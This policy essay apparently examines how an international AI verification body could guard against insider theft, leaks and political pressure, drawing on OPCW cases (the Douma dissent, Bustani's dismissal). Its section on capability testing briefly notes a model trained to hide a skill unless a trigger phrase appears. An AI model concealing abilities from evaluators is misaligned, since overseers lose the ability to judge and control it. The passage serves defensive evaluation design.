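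A single insider, such as an administrator with full rights to the storage system, might need only a drive and a few unobserved minutes to steal its contents. Stealing a bomb's worth of nuclear material would be harder, because the thief would have to move something heavy and detectable past guards and radiation monitors.

Inspectors can take some secrets without copying anything to a drive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. The transformer's inventors published it, but an inspector who saw an unpublished idea of similar value in a company's training code could memorize it.

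Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see this kind of code, because a developer planning a training run of more than 10²² operations would have to show them all its code and data. The developer would supervise and log their access, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices off the site. These are sensible rules against copying, but they don't cover what inspectors remember.

The draft also requires developers to hand over checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training), including the finished model, whenever the technical body asks. Within a few years the body could be storing models from every major developer. The draft limits the danger from theft by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a leading model of late 2024. Under an agreement that allowed larger runs, the collection would be a better target for thieves than any single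 company.

It would be safer for inspectors to test models on the developer's site and keep only a fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights. If anyone changes the weights, the code no longer matches, but nobody can rebuild the model from it.

### Sending two inspectors

Sending inspectors in pairs reduces how much a verification body has to trust any one of them. Suppose that 2 per cent of inspectors secretly work for someone else. If the body makes 500 visits a year with one inspector each, about 10 visits will involve a compromised inspector (500 × 0.02). If it sends pairs instead, and a theft needs both inspectors to take part, only visits where both are compromised are at risk. If the two inspectors' loyalties are independent, the chance of this on any visit is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. At 500 visits a year, that is 0.2 visits a year, or one every five years on average.

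The calculation depends on the two inspectors being independent of each other, which is often untrue. A government that can order one of its citizens to cooperate can order two, and it can threaten both families. Two engineers from the same company may both hold its shares and hope to return to it. If one inspector in such a pair is compromised, the other is much more likely to be compromised as well.

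A hypothetical inspectorate has 200 inspectors, 20 from each of ten countries. Four of them (2 per cent), all from the same country, are compromised. Every inspector makes the same number of visits.

| How the body staffs 500 visits | Visits with at least one compromised inspector | Visits where everyone is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 10 | 10 |
| Two inspectors, with independent risks | About 20 | 0.2 |
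| Two from the same country, with all four compromised people in one country | About 18 | 1.6 |
| Two from different countries, with the same four compromised people | 20 | 0 |

Pairing compatriots makes a fully compromised visit about eight times as likely as in the independent case. Mixing nationalities removes the risk here, but only because a single government recruited all four. The risk would return if an intelligence service paid foreigners, or if the governments involved were allied, like the five countries that shared security clearances at the time of UNSCOM. The body should therefore avoid pairing former colleagues or inspectors from countries that are close intelligence allies. It should also change partners often and announce pairs late, so that nobody has time to recruit both members.

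Pairing also exposes each site to twice as many people. In the example, the number of visits with at least one compromised inspector rises from 10 to about 20. This hardly matters for theft by copying, as long as the honest partner is watching, but it does for anything an inspector can memorise, because nobody can see her doing it. A body that relies on pairs should therefore send few people into the rooms where the most valuable ideas are visible.

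The MIRI draft uses the strongest form of pairing. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the training site and approve in writing before a large run can start. The two inspectors are unlikely to collude against each other's governments. But if the developer is French or Indian, both powers get to read its code, and either can hold up its work by refusing to sign.

### Equipment that never leaves

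Inspectors can learn less if a machine does the inspecting, but both sides then have to trust the machine. The inspected state fears that the machine secretly records more than it should, while the inspectors fear that the state has rigged it to show innocence.

One solution is for both sides to examine the design and then choose at random among identical copies. Suppose the body brings ten devices. The inspected state picks two at random for installation, and its engineers take the other eight apart. If the body had hidden a recorder in one of the ten, the engineers would have a four in five chance of finding it. Hiding recorders in more devices would make discovery more likely. If the state supplies the devices, the inspectors can check for rigging in the same way.

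Once a device has handled secret data, it stays on the site permanently, because its memory might still hold some of that data. Inspectors therefore cannot take it home to check for tampering. They have to rely on seals, cameras and surprise visits, and a capable state has months between visits to look for ways around them.

Information can also stay on the site. Under the standard IAEA safeguards agreement, a state may ask inspectors to read particularly sensitive design information on its premises, but must keep it available there for them to consult again. The United States has used this provision, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules treat withholding a document from the public and withholding it from physical transfer to the IAEA as separate questions. An AI developer could put its training code in a reading room on the same terms. An analyst who noticed something odd a month later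 would have to travel back to check it, and the developer would learn from the visit what interested her.

### Answers without the data behind them

Information barriers, which show inspectors a result but not the data behind it, come from nuclear disarmament. From 2007, British and Norwegian laboratories worked on a device to check whether a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium. The device measured the radiation but showed only a green or red light, because the full reading would reveal design secrets.

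For AI, the question might be whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit. The barrier would read the logs, do the calculation and report yes or no. This eases what *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls the transparency-security tradeoff, the belief that a state makes itself less secure by showing enough to prove its compliance. The paper describes this belief as the central political obstacle to some agreements.

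Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, and a series of them can reveal much more. An inspector who could choose a new limit each time could keep asking whether the size of a run was above or below the midpoint of the remaining range. Twenty answers would separate about a million possibilities, enough to determine the size almost exactly. The agreement should therefore list the permitted questions and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

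Trust in the hardware is a bigger problem. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1970s processor with a few thousand transistors, because it is hard to hide anything in such a simple chip. Counting chip-hours might be possible on something almost as simple, but re-running part of a training job takes modern AI chips, and a single Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors. Most such chips are designed by American companies and made in Taiwan, so Chinese experts would have reason to suspect a hidden function, and American experts would suspect a Chinese chip.

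*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes devices that both sides would vet and attach to the cables between AI chips. The devices would compare the traffic with what the operator had declared. They might work in existing data centres, which would save years. But a device that reads all the traffic between the chips may also have access to the model weights, so a badly designed one could be used to steal them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information, and they call for tight limits on what the devices can do. They expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research has advanced a good deal.

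### A data centre that both sides have checked

Harack and colleagues propose running the sensitive calculations in a separate building. Data centres would install narrow-purpose verification hardware, and the states would create a "mutually verified data center" that could run computations without revealing the private data in them. Harack and colleagues think rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious work.

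In one possible design, experts from both sides would examine the centre's building, chips and software before anything secret arrived. The hardware at a developer's site would record fingerprints of the work done there. Inspectors would pick a sample, and the developer would send the matching files to the centre in encrypted form. Machines at the centre would check the files against the fingerprints and repeat the calculation. They would then release the agreed answer and erase everything else, without any inspector reading the code or accessing the weights.

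This is the best protection so far against an inspector's memory, because she has nothing to remember. But it shifts trust from the inspector to the people who approve the hardware and software at the start. If one side hid a flaw that the other missed, it could collect secrets from every later test without sending anyone into a building. When inspectors test a model's abilities, they will also want to keep the questions secret so that developers cannot prepare for them, but a developer that cannot read the test has to trust that it does not also extract something from the model.

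The state that hosts the centre could seize it in a crisis, along with the files held there at the time. If there were two centres, one in each rival's territory, each rival could respond to a seizure by seizing the centre it hosts, but two centres would cost twice as much and double the number of buildings to guard. A neutral host would have less reason to seize the files, but perhaps less ability to keep others out. The OPCW's experience in The Hague suggests that the founders should consider the quality of a host's counter-intelligence before its neutrality.

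Five years is also a long time for an inspectorate that may have to start in a crisis. In the meantime it would depend on inspectors working in pairs, sealed equipment and supervised code reading, and inspectors would still remember a good deal of what they learned.

### Whether member states should get the data

Inspection data can also leave a body lawfully, when the agreement requires the body to share them with governments. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort alongside the technical body. The body would have to give both countries everything it receives or produces, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, without filtering or withholding anything.

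The reason given for sharing the raw data with both governments is that neither would stake its security on someone else's analysis, which is probably right. With the raw data, each could catch an honest mistake or a finding that a nervous director had softened. Bribing someone in the secretariat would achieve less, since analysts from two hostile governments would check the work. Both governments would also have equal access to the body's files on each other. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to share almost all the data that their missiles transmitted in test flights.

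Every member would have to register the location of each cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, along with the type and number of chips and how they are connected, and update the register every 90 days. All of this information would go to the United States and China. The same draft permits members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities where someone is building a forbidden AI, and Scher and colleagues list as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable. A third country such as India or Brazil could fairly describe its declaration as a target list, and this time the agreement's text would support the complaint.

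Full sharing would also discourage the people and governments whose tips the body relies on. If an American satellite found a hidden data centre in China and Washington told the technical body, the body would have to tell Beijing. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues mention the usual rule among intelligence services that nobody passes on shared information without the supplier's permission. Their sharing clause makes no exception for such information, so the services would probably hold back their best material.

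Whistleblowers would run the greatest risk. One paragraph of the draft's Article X protects their identity and allows disclosure only when strictly necessary. A later paragraph requires the body to pass on everything to the United States and China, and nothing in the article settles which prevails. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret cluster would be wise to assume that China would learn their identity. Similarly, both this draft and a companion text, *Article XIII*, bar governments from access to models they did not train, yet the duty to pass on everything would seem to cover the checkpoints that developers give the body.

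Keeping the data inside the body, as Blix did with intelligence at UNMOVIC, would avoid most of this. But if only the secretariat can see the evidence, other governments have to accept or reject its findings without being able to check them, and a compromised or timid secretariat could go undetected for years. An accused state could also claim that the evidence did not exist.

A body with many members could let governments check its work without giving them its files:

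- Every member receives the finding, a list of the measurements and the method.
- Analysts from council members can examine the records in a guarded room at headquarters and run their own calculations, but can take out only the results.
- No government receives a whistleblower's name, the source of a tip or a model's weights.
- If the council opens a case, the accused state receives the evidence against it, with sources removed.

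Analysts in the guarded room could still memorise what they read, and some would work for intelligence services. The body could limit what they learn by replacing the names and exact locations of sites with code numbers, except in an open case. The United States and China might still refuse to join without the raw data. The founders could then let the two countries exchange raw data only about their own sites, since each would reveal about as much as it learned.

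## Turning observations into findings, and handling dissent

Each round of drafting between an inspector's notes and the published report gives someone a chance to soften or sharpen the wording, and inspectors who think the result is wrong need a way to object. In the best-known dispute of this kind, two inspectors challenged the OPCW's report on a 2018 attack in Douma, Syria.

### From field notes to published report

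Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors must give the state their preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing an ordinary inspection. The state's representative countersigns to acknowledge seeing them. The inspectors then have 10 days to write a final report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Inspectors who disagree may attach "differing observations" to the report. The state can add comments but cannot change the text, and the report must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

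These rules don't cover everything that managers might do to a text before it is published. A new body could settle in advance who may change the text at each stage:

| Stage | Who may change the text | Permitted grounds | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field notes and readings | Only the inspector, by adding a correction | A recording error | The original and the correction |
| Laboratory results | Only the laboratory | A failed control or a faulty instrument | Both results |
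| Team's draft | The team leader, after consulting the team | New evidence or an error | Every version, with names and reasons |
| Peer review | The authors, after reading the reviewers' comments | A weak method or missing evidence | Comments and written replies |
| Management review | The authors, at the head's written request | Secrecy, mandate or clarity | The request and the team's answer |
| State's comments | Nobody; the state adds its own text | Any | The comments, unedited |
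| Public version | The head, by removing secrets | Agreed types of secret | The full text, which the council receives |

The World Bank's managers changed China's score at the management stage. The head of an inspectorate needs some say at that stage, because a careless sentence could reveal a secret or go beyond the mandate. But the head should have no power over the words that express confidence, because changing "possible" to "likely" changes the finding even if every measurement stays the same.

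Laboratory evidence is easier to protect because chemists can repeat the test. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may keep part of each sample or take a duplicate for its own chemists to analyse. When the OPCW has a sample analysed away from the site, it must use at least two laboratories it has approved. It can also include control samples, whose contents it already knows, to catch a careless or dishonest laboratory.

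A state can misuse control samples too. In April 2018 Sergei Lavrov read from a confidential laboratory report on the Skripal poisoning and suggested that the poison was BZ, an incapacitating agent, rather than the nerve agent Britain had named. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), the laboratory had found BZ only in a control sample. The OPCW explained this a few days later. Before any case begins, an inspectorate should announce that it uses controls, so that nobody can present one as suppressed evidence.

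Peer reviewers should see both the draft and the evidence left out of it. Otherwise they may approve a report that is consistent with all the evidence it cites but omits the best objection to it.

The people who collect evidence should not also have to explain it to governments. In July 2018, member states questioned the leader of the team that was still investigating the Douma attack. A team leader may infer from an ambassador's question, even an innocent one, which answer a government wants. A separate office could take such questions in writing, pass them to the whole team and return the team's written answers.

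### The Douma investigation

On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive, an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town outside Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the government and bombed Syria before OPCW inspectors could enter the town. This publicly committed three influential OPCW members to the view that the government was responsible.

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could say whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. Brendan Whelan, a chemist with more than 16 years at the OPCW, was a member of the mission and the main author of its first draft, which ran to more than 100 pages. He stayed at the command post in Damascus because he had not completed the training for field work. That summer the OPCW published a 34-page interim report and held back the rest for further analysis.

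The two sides give different but compatible accounts of the drafting. In *Highly Protected*, Maté (2026) takes the dissenters' side and writes that senior officials tried to issue a "doctored" substitute, which Whelan stopped by emailing a last-minute protest. The OPCW points out that Whelan later confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters had agreed on the version it released.

Whelan's main objection concerned medical evidence. In June 2018 he and colleagues consulted German military toxicologists. *OPCW Forced To Pay Damages To Whistleblower*, a blog post by The307 that calls the attack a false flag, quotes leaked minutes of the meeting, in which the toxicologists found the victims' symptoms "inconsistent with exposure to chlorine". In particular, they thought the heavy froth at the victims' mouths would not have appeared in the three or four hours before the bodies were filmed.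 Whelan included this opinion in his draft.

The final report came out on 1 March 2019, six months after Whelan's contract had ended. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, likely chlorine, as a weapon. It mentioned neither the German opinion nor the meeting.

The other dissenter, Ian Henderson, had helped the mission from the Damascus command post and taken measurements at one site. He studied two gas cylinders that had apparently fallen through or onto roofs, and judged it more likely that someone had placed them there by hand. His summary is dated 27 February 2019, two days before the final report. According to Al-Bab, the OPCW told him his study touched on who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that he should give it to a new team set up to identify attackers. That reason is not fully convincing, because the mission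 itself had asked outside experts to assess the cylinders.

### The leaks and the 2020 inquiry

In May 2019 a group of academics who disputed the Syrian attacks published Henderson's summary on their website. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened an inquiry in July. His deputy led it with two external investigators, as the deputy told member states in OPCW (2020).

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) presents the inquiry's findings, referring to Henderson as "Inspector A" and Whelan as "Inspector B". The investigators interviewed 29 people, including current and former staff, and examined emails and other electronic records. Henderson did not reply to an invitation to review the draft. Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered contrary to its procedures.

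The case against Henderson is detailed. In July 2018, according to the report, he approached companies about an engineering study without permission, and the team leader told him to stop. He then recruited university professors and let them believe the OPCW had engaged them. He later got written permission from a senior official who did not know he had been told to stop. He told that official he would share only public material, but the investigators found highly protected documents and images on the USB drive he gave the professors. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

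The findings on Whelan are thinner. After leaving the OPCW, he discussed highly protected information with its staff, some of whom had no need to know it. The investigators also cited his letter to Arias challenging the final report as evidence that he wanted continued influence over the investigation. They found too little evidence that either man had given Henderson's summary to the website, but called both men's breaches of confidentiality "deliberate and premeditated".

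To prevent a repeat, the OPCW promised more confidentiality training, annual written attestations by staff and a review of its secrecy rules. None of these measures would give inspectors a better way to object to a draft.

By then Whelan had gone public. In October 2019, under the name "Alex", he presented his evidence in Brussels to a panel that a campaign group had invited. WikiLeaks began publishing internal documents the following month.

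### What the tribunal decided

Whelan challenged his sanction at the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, the court that had ruled for Peter Duberg in 1955. It decided the case in late 2025, but few people noticed until the end of April 2026. Transcend Media Service's *Highly Protected* (2026) links to the decision as Judgment No. 5122. Whelan's supporters and critics describe the result in much the same way:

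- The tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022, according to Almassian, in *Whistleblower Vindicated*.
- It found that the OPCW had denied Whelan due process by not properly informing him of the charges. L'Antidiplomatico's *Douma. L’OPCW condannata per diffamazione* adds that he never received the full investigation report.
- It awarded him €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. According to Al-Bab, he had originally asked for €350,000.

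The accounts are less clear about whether the 2020 inquiry report must be withdrawn. L'Antidiplomatico writes that the OPCW must remove it from its website. Al-Bab, whose author is a critic of Whelan, says the tribunal "appears" to have called for its withdrawal, and notes that the report was still online in May 2026.

The tribunal did not decide what happened in Douma, as even Almassian acknowledges in an account sympathetic to Whelan. None of these accounts reports a ruling that Whelan had obeyed the secrecy rules, and he could have broken them even if the procedure used to punish him was unfair. L'Antidiplomatico's headline says the OPCW lost a defamation case, but the article describes a failure of due process.

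Maté emphasizes the OPCW's admission, in its written defence in the case, that the toxicologists' information, which it had classified as highly protected, "was not included in the Final Report". This confirms the omission but does not explain it, and it is not a finding by the judges. Secrecy could explain why the OPCW withheld the experts' names, but not why the report didn't disclose that any expert had disagreed.

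### Whether the conclusion was right

The mission did most of its analysis after both dissenters had stopped working on the case. Late in 2018 it consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, who used computer models. Henderson had not seen their assessments, the laboratory results or the witness interviews. His study might still have been right about the cylinders, but he could not have weighed it against that evidence.

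A separate OPCW team later investigated who was responsible. In January 2023, after nearly two years' work, it concluded that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinders and that 43 people had died, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The team traced the flight to Dumayr airbase. It also consulted another toxicologist, who judged the symptoms "overall, consistent with exposure to chlorine gas in very high concentrations".

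Maté objects that this toxicologist, whom the OPCW did not name, assessed selected witness accounts and did not address the froth visible in the videos. The objection is fair, and no one has publicly reconciled the two expert opinions. Whelan also argues that the chlorinated chemicals in some samples were no more concentrated than they are in nature. But he told Arias that he was challenging how the evidence was handled, not necessarily the claim that an attack had happened.

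On the public evidence, the OPCW's conclusion is more likely right than wrong. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than criminal proof, and two OPCW teams reached compatible results in different ways. Because both teams worked for the same organisation, the second was not a fully independent check on the first.

Better evidence may come from Syria itself. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports that the new government has supported 32 OPCW visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents since Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024. Because the new government has reasons to blame Assad, investigators would have to authenticate any flight records they found.

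### Whether the OPCW handled the dissent properly

Arias told member states that the two men were "not whistleblowers" but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". The OPCW's argument is stronger than that remark suggests. Its witnesses in Syria risked their lives by talking, and they needed to know that inspectors would keep files confidential. An organisation also cannot let former employees keep reopening a case, especially if they have not seen the later evidence.

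Whelan (2026) describes several attempts to raise the matter internally. He wrote to Arias in March 2019 and got no reply. When he asked for a meeting in April, he learned that the chief of cabinet would first have to consider a letter from him. That official had been France's representative to the OPCW when France joined the bombing of Syria. In June, Arias answered with a reminder of Whelan's secrecy agreement. In August, Whelan emailed two former colleagues who had met the German toxicologists with him, and the chief of cabinet told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan says he became a suspect in the leak the same day.

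The two sides also disagree about July 2018, when member states questioned the team leader. The OPCW told the tribunal that Whelan came to the office every day demanding to see the questions and answers, and that he had already handed over his work on 12 July. Whelan says he asked once. He quotes a letter from Arias saying that Whelan remained on the team until he completed the handover by 3 August. If Arias's letter is accurate, the OPCW kept the main author of the interim report from seeing the answers about it while he was still on the team.

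The OPCW handled this badly, even if its conclusion about Douma was right and both men broke its rules. Whelan had complained to Arias, who then chose his own deputy to lead the inquiry and presented its findings to governments. L'Antidiplomatico, summarising Maté, reports that the OPCW accused Whelan at the tribunal of having "sown discord" by sharing his concerns with a senior manager. If sharing doubts with a manager counts as misconduct, a cautious inspector will stay silent.

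Whelan's case also shows that, with short contracts, the main author of a draft may leave before the final report appears. Former team members should have a right to read the parts of the final draft that rest on their work, under the secrecy rules they have already signed, and to comment before publication.

### Four ways to handle dissent

The least demanding option is a signed dissent kept on file. Any team member could record a disagreement and the evidence for it, and the team leader would have to answer before the report went out. Whelan's point about the toxicologists would have fitted on one page. A state could exploit this by having an inspector who is its citizen dissent from every adverse finding, then leaking a dissent when convenient. To limit this, the body should accept only dissents that cite specific evidence and arrive by a deadline. Even a genuine dissent may have little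 effect, since a manager can answer it with a sentence and forget it.

Showing dissents to the governing council makes them harder to ignore, but does not ensure that they change the decision. In October 2002 an American intelligence assessment concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's analysts recorded their disagreement in the same document, but the government went to war anyway, and the analysts were later proved right. A dissent might also give nervous governments on the council a respectable excuse to abstain. If council members learned who wrote it, they could reward or threaten the author. The council should therefore receive the dissent and the team's reply without names, and be allowed to send a report back only once, with a deadline.

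The Douma dispute has reached the council anyway. Robinson, a campaigner on Whelan's side, reports in *Brazil raises the Douma Deception at the OPCW Executive Council* that Brazil raised the case there after the ruling became public. By then governments were discussing years-old leaked papers instead of a dissent and a reply written at the time.

An outside scientific panel suits technical disputes best. It could have given the German toxicologists and the 2023 toxicologist the same photographs, witness statements and gas estimates, and asked them to explain why they disagreed. The 2019 Brussels panel is a poor model because its organisers chose the members and it heard only one side. A state could demand a panel for every finding to gain time, or lobby for friendly scientists. To prevent this, the body could appoint a standing list of cleared scientists before any case arises and draw three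 by lot for each dispute. The original finding would stand during their review, which might last 60 days.

Scientific panels cannot help an inspector who fears for her job or safety. The Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW’s attacks on Douma whistleblowers* reports that another former senior OPCW official attributed their silence to outside pressure and possible threats to their family. Staff in this position need a protected channel for complaints, which should also be open to former staff. Whoever receives the complaints should have clearance for all the body's secrets, so that making a complaint never breaches confidentiality, and the head of the body should not be able to dismiss or instruct that person.

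Existing protection for dissenting staff at international organisations is unreliable. Francesco Zambon, a World Health Organization (WHO) official, said he was demoted and isolated after WHO withdrew a report within 24 hours of publishing it. WHO's own appeal board thought he was most likely entitled to protection, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*. But in February 2025 the tribunal that later ruled for Whelan dismissed Zambon's claims of retaliation, according to the network's *CSOs Release Statement on Dr Zambon Tribunal Result* (2025). Taking complaints outside the organisation is also risky. The UN Dispute Tribunal's *Judgment No. UNDT/2023/123* (2023) describes a senior official warning an employee that she would breach her duties if she took her complaints to any external entity.

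A state could use a protected channel to plant a false complaint just before a vote, or tell an agent who is about to be caught to claim protection. Complaints should therefore not suspend a finding, and protection should cover the complaint but not earlier leaks. If the recipient gives no reasoned answer within 90 days, the complainant should be able to go to a named outside body, such as a panel of retired judges with security clearance. Otherwise, someone with a serious complaint may well go to a newspaper.

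An inspectorate should probably have all four, since they deal with different problems. None would stop a determined government from attacking the report. Russia's UN ambassador dismissed an OPCW report on attacks in 2017 as biased and careless, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia*. That case involved no comparable revolt by inspectors. In April 2019 Russia also criticised the OPCW's work on Douma, and according to Al-Bab its criticism closely resembled Henderson's unpublished study. A dissent that the OPCW had already published and answered would have been less useful to Moscow.

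### Findings about what a model can do

Chemists can agree on what would count as finding chlorine, but an AI inspectorate might have to decide whether a model can, for example, break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Disagreement among honest inspectors would then be normal. If ten evaluators each had an independent one-in-ten chance of disagreeing with a sound finding, at least one would disagree about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

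Suppose an agreement forbids the release of any model that succeeds at such a break-in more than 10 per cent of the time. Inspectors run 50 attempts and the model succeeds in three, or 6 per cent. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent, so the test does not show whether the model exceeds the limit. If they ran 500 attempts and saw 30 successes, the range would narrow to roughly 4 to 9 per cent, and the model would pass.

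If an evaluator thinks the team tested the model badly, repeating the same test will not resolve the objection. Better instructions, more time or extra software might raise the success rate from 6 to 25 per cent. The developer might also have trained the model to hide the skill unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. A success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right method. Reports should therefore say "did not succeed in these tests" and list what the testers tried, and only the evaluators should be allowed to change that wording to "cannot".

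The closest equivalent of a split sample is a sealed copy of the model, kept on the developer's site. A second team, whose members come from different countries and former employers than the first team's, would test the copy with its own methods before seeing the first team's results. The inspected state could run its own tests on the same copy. The body could divide its test questions into two sets of similar difficulty, hand over one with the results and keep the other secret for later models.

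The body could also use control samples, occasionally giving evaluators a model in which its own engineers had hidden a known skill. If a team missed the skill in four models out of ten, the council would know how much weight to give the team's next clean report.

Evaluators could record their disagreement as numbers by each writing down, before any discussion, how likely it is that the model exceeds the limit. Suppose nine evaluators answer 15, 55, 60, 60, 70, 75, 80, 80 and 85 per cent. The middle answer is 70. If a government bribed one of those who said 80 to say zero, the middle answer would fall only to 60. A rule that treats a middle answer above 50 as a breach would still find a breach, so one corrupt evaluator could not reverse this finding.

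The inspected state would still quote the evaluator who said 15. The body could reply more easily if it published the spread of answers with every finding, including those that clear a state, because governments would then be used to some disagreement. That evaluator should also have to explain her answer. She may have noticed that the test network had a flaw no real network would have, in which case the other eight should run the test again.

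## Protecting the head of the body and its budget

Even when evaluators record honest numbers, the head of the verification body decides much of what happens to those numbers. The head also renews contracts, waives immunity and tells the governing council when a state has refused too many inspectors. A government that can dismiss the head, or offer her a better job, can try to influence findings through her without approaching any inspector. A government that pays a fifth of the budget may not even need to approach the head, because she knows that an adverse finding could put that money at risk.

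### How the OPCW lost its first Director-General

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the OPCW in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term was due to end, the member states renewed it by acclamation until May 2005. Colin Powell, the new American secretary of state, wrote to him in February 2001 that the organisation's achievements were "very impressive".

A year later the United States tried to remove him from office. OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) reproduces the letters in which Bustani described the campaign to governments. In January 2002 American diplomats asked Brazil to recall him, as if he were its employee. On 18 February they told two people in his office that he should leave within 30 days to avoid damage to his reputation. Ten days later they asked him directly to resign, and he refused.

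John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, came to The Hague in March. Bustani told The Intercept (2018) that Bolton gave him 24 hours to leave and added, "We know where your kids live." An Associated Press account in the Sun Journal, written while Bolton was awaiting confirmation as UN ambassador, draws on other people's memories of the visit, including those of a Bustani aide who recalled Bolton walking out after saying something like "Now we'll do it the other way". That account does not mention the children, so the threat to them rests on what Bustani remembered sixteen years later.

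The United States first asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. The proposal needed 28 votes but received 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April with immediate effect.

The charges were mostly about management. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reports that the State Department circulated a paper with 30 complaints. At the special session, Donald Mahley, the American representative, accused Bustani of poor financial management, arbitrary treatment of staff and disdain for the Executive Council (*Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, 2002). Mahley conceded that the OPCW's money troubles were "not solely of the Director-General's making". He also quoted a private document of 5 April, in which Bustani offered to replace his Australian deputy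 with an American "freely chosen by the United States" if that would make the session unnecessary. Also on 5 April, Bustani told every member's foreign minister that he would give large contributors no special treatment.

Bustani replied that the OPCW's chief financial officers had all been Americans nominated by Washington, and that no auditor had reported mismanagement. He blamed the cuts in inspections on inadequate budgets and late payments by members, including the United States, which owed €1.6 million. He offered to let an independent body investigate him, but said the United States declined.

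Bustani also said that the Americans resented his attempts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors could have gone there while Washington was arguing that it had chemical weapons. Avis Bohlen, a former deputy to Bolton, told the Associated Press that this "made Bolton decide he had to go". Bolton called Iraq "completely irrelevant" to Bustani's responsibilities. Bohlen and Ralph Earle, another American arms negotiator, disagreed, but both said that the idea of removing Bustani had not started with Bolton. Earle also thought Bustani managed badly.

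Some of the complaints about management may therefore have been true, but nobody independent examined them before the vote. When the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, visited The Hague the following month, OPCW and State Department officials limited its access. If Mahley quoted the letter about the deputy fairly, it reflects badly on Bustani, who had refused to take instructions but was now using a senior post to bargain. It would also show how the threat of dismissal can affect the staff.

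### How 49 per cent became two-thirds

The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) records 48 votes for dismissing Bustani, seven against and 43 abstentions. The conference of member states needs a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions, so the motion passed with 87 per cent (48 of 55). If abstentions had counted, it would have failed with 49 per cent (48 of 98). The 48 states that voted to dismiss him made up a third of the OPCW's 145 members.

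In the Executive Council, the two-thirds majority is calculated from all members, so abstaining had the same effect as voting no. The United States lost under that rule in March but won under the conference's rule in April. If the conference had used the council's rule, the motion would have needed 97 votes.

Bustani had warned governments three weeks earlier that abstaining would help the motion. If 18 of the 43 governments that abstained had voted against it, the motion would have failed with 48 votes to 25, just short of the two-thirds it needed. Many of those that abstained probably wanted to avoid choosing between Washington and an official they had no quarrel with.

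They also had to consider the budget, because the United States paid 22 per cent of it and had threatened to stop paying if Bustani stayed. In his speech, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21* (2002), he said that only €6 million of that year's American contribution was still unpaid, and asked, "Is the OPCW's independence this cheap?" On 15 May, about three weeks after the vote, the OPCW announced that the United States had paid in full, according to the Acronym Institute.

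### What the tribunal decided

The OPCW's legal adviser had told the Executive Council in March that members could not remove a Director-General in mid-term. A second *Note by the Director-General* (2002) gives his opinion that the Convention fixes a four-year term, protects the Director-General's independence and provides no way to end the appointment early. The day after the dismissal, Ambassador Mahley compared the member states to a company's shareholders and said that the Director-General "serves at their pleasure" (*Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*, 2002).

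Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, the court that later ruled for Brendan Whelan. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision, which no employment court could review. The Tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that the Director-General was an international civil servant with a right to a court, because the Convention forbids him, like the inspectors, to take instructions. It also held that ending a civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision "even if it is based on political considerations", and even when the organisation's highest body makes it.

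The judges reasoned that a fixed term helps protect the head's independence, but only if the states that made the appointment cannot end it whenever they like. They did not rule out dismissal for grave misconduct, but said the accused must first be able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such hearing, and the judges called the reasons for his dismissal "extremely vague".

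The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, less what he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he planned to give to an OPCW programme for developing countries. He had not asked for reinstatement, so the tribunal did not order it. His successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had by then been in the post for a year.

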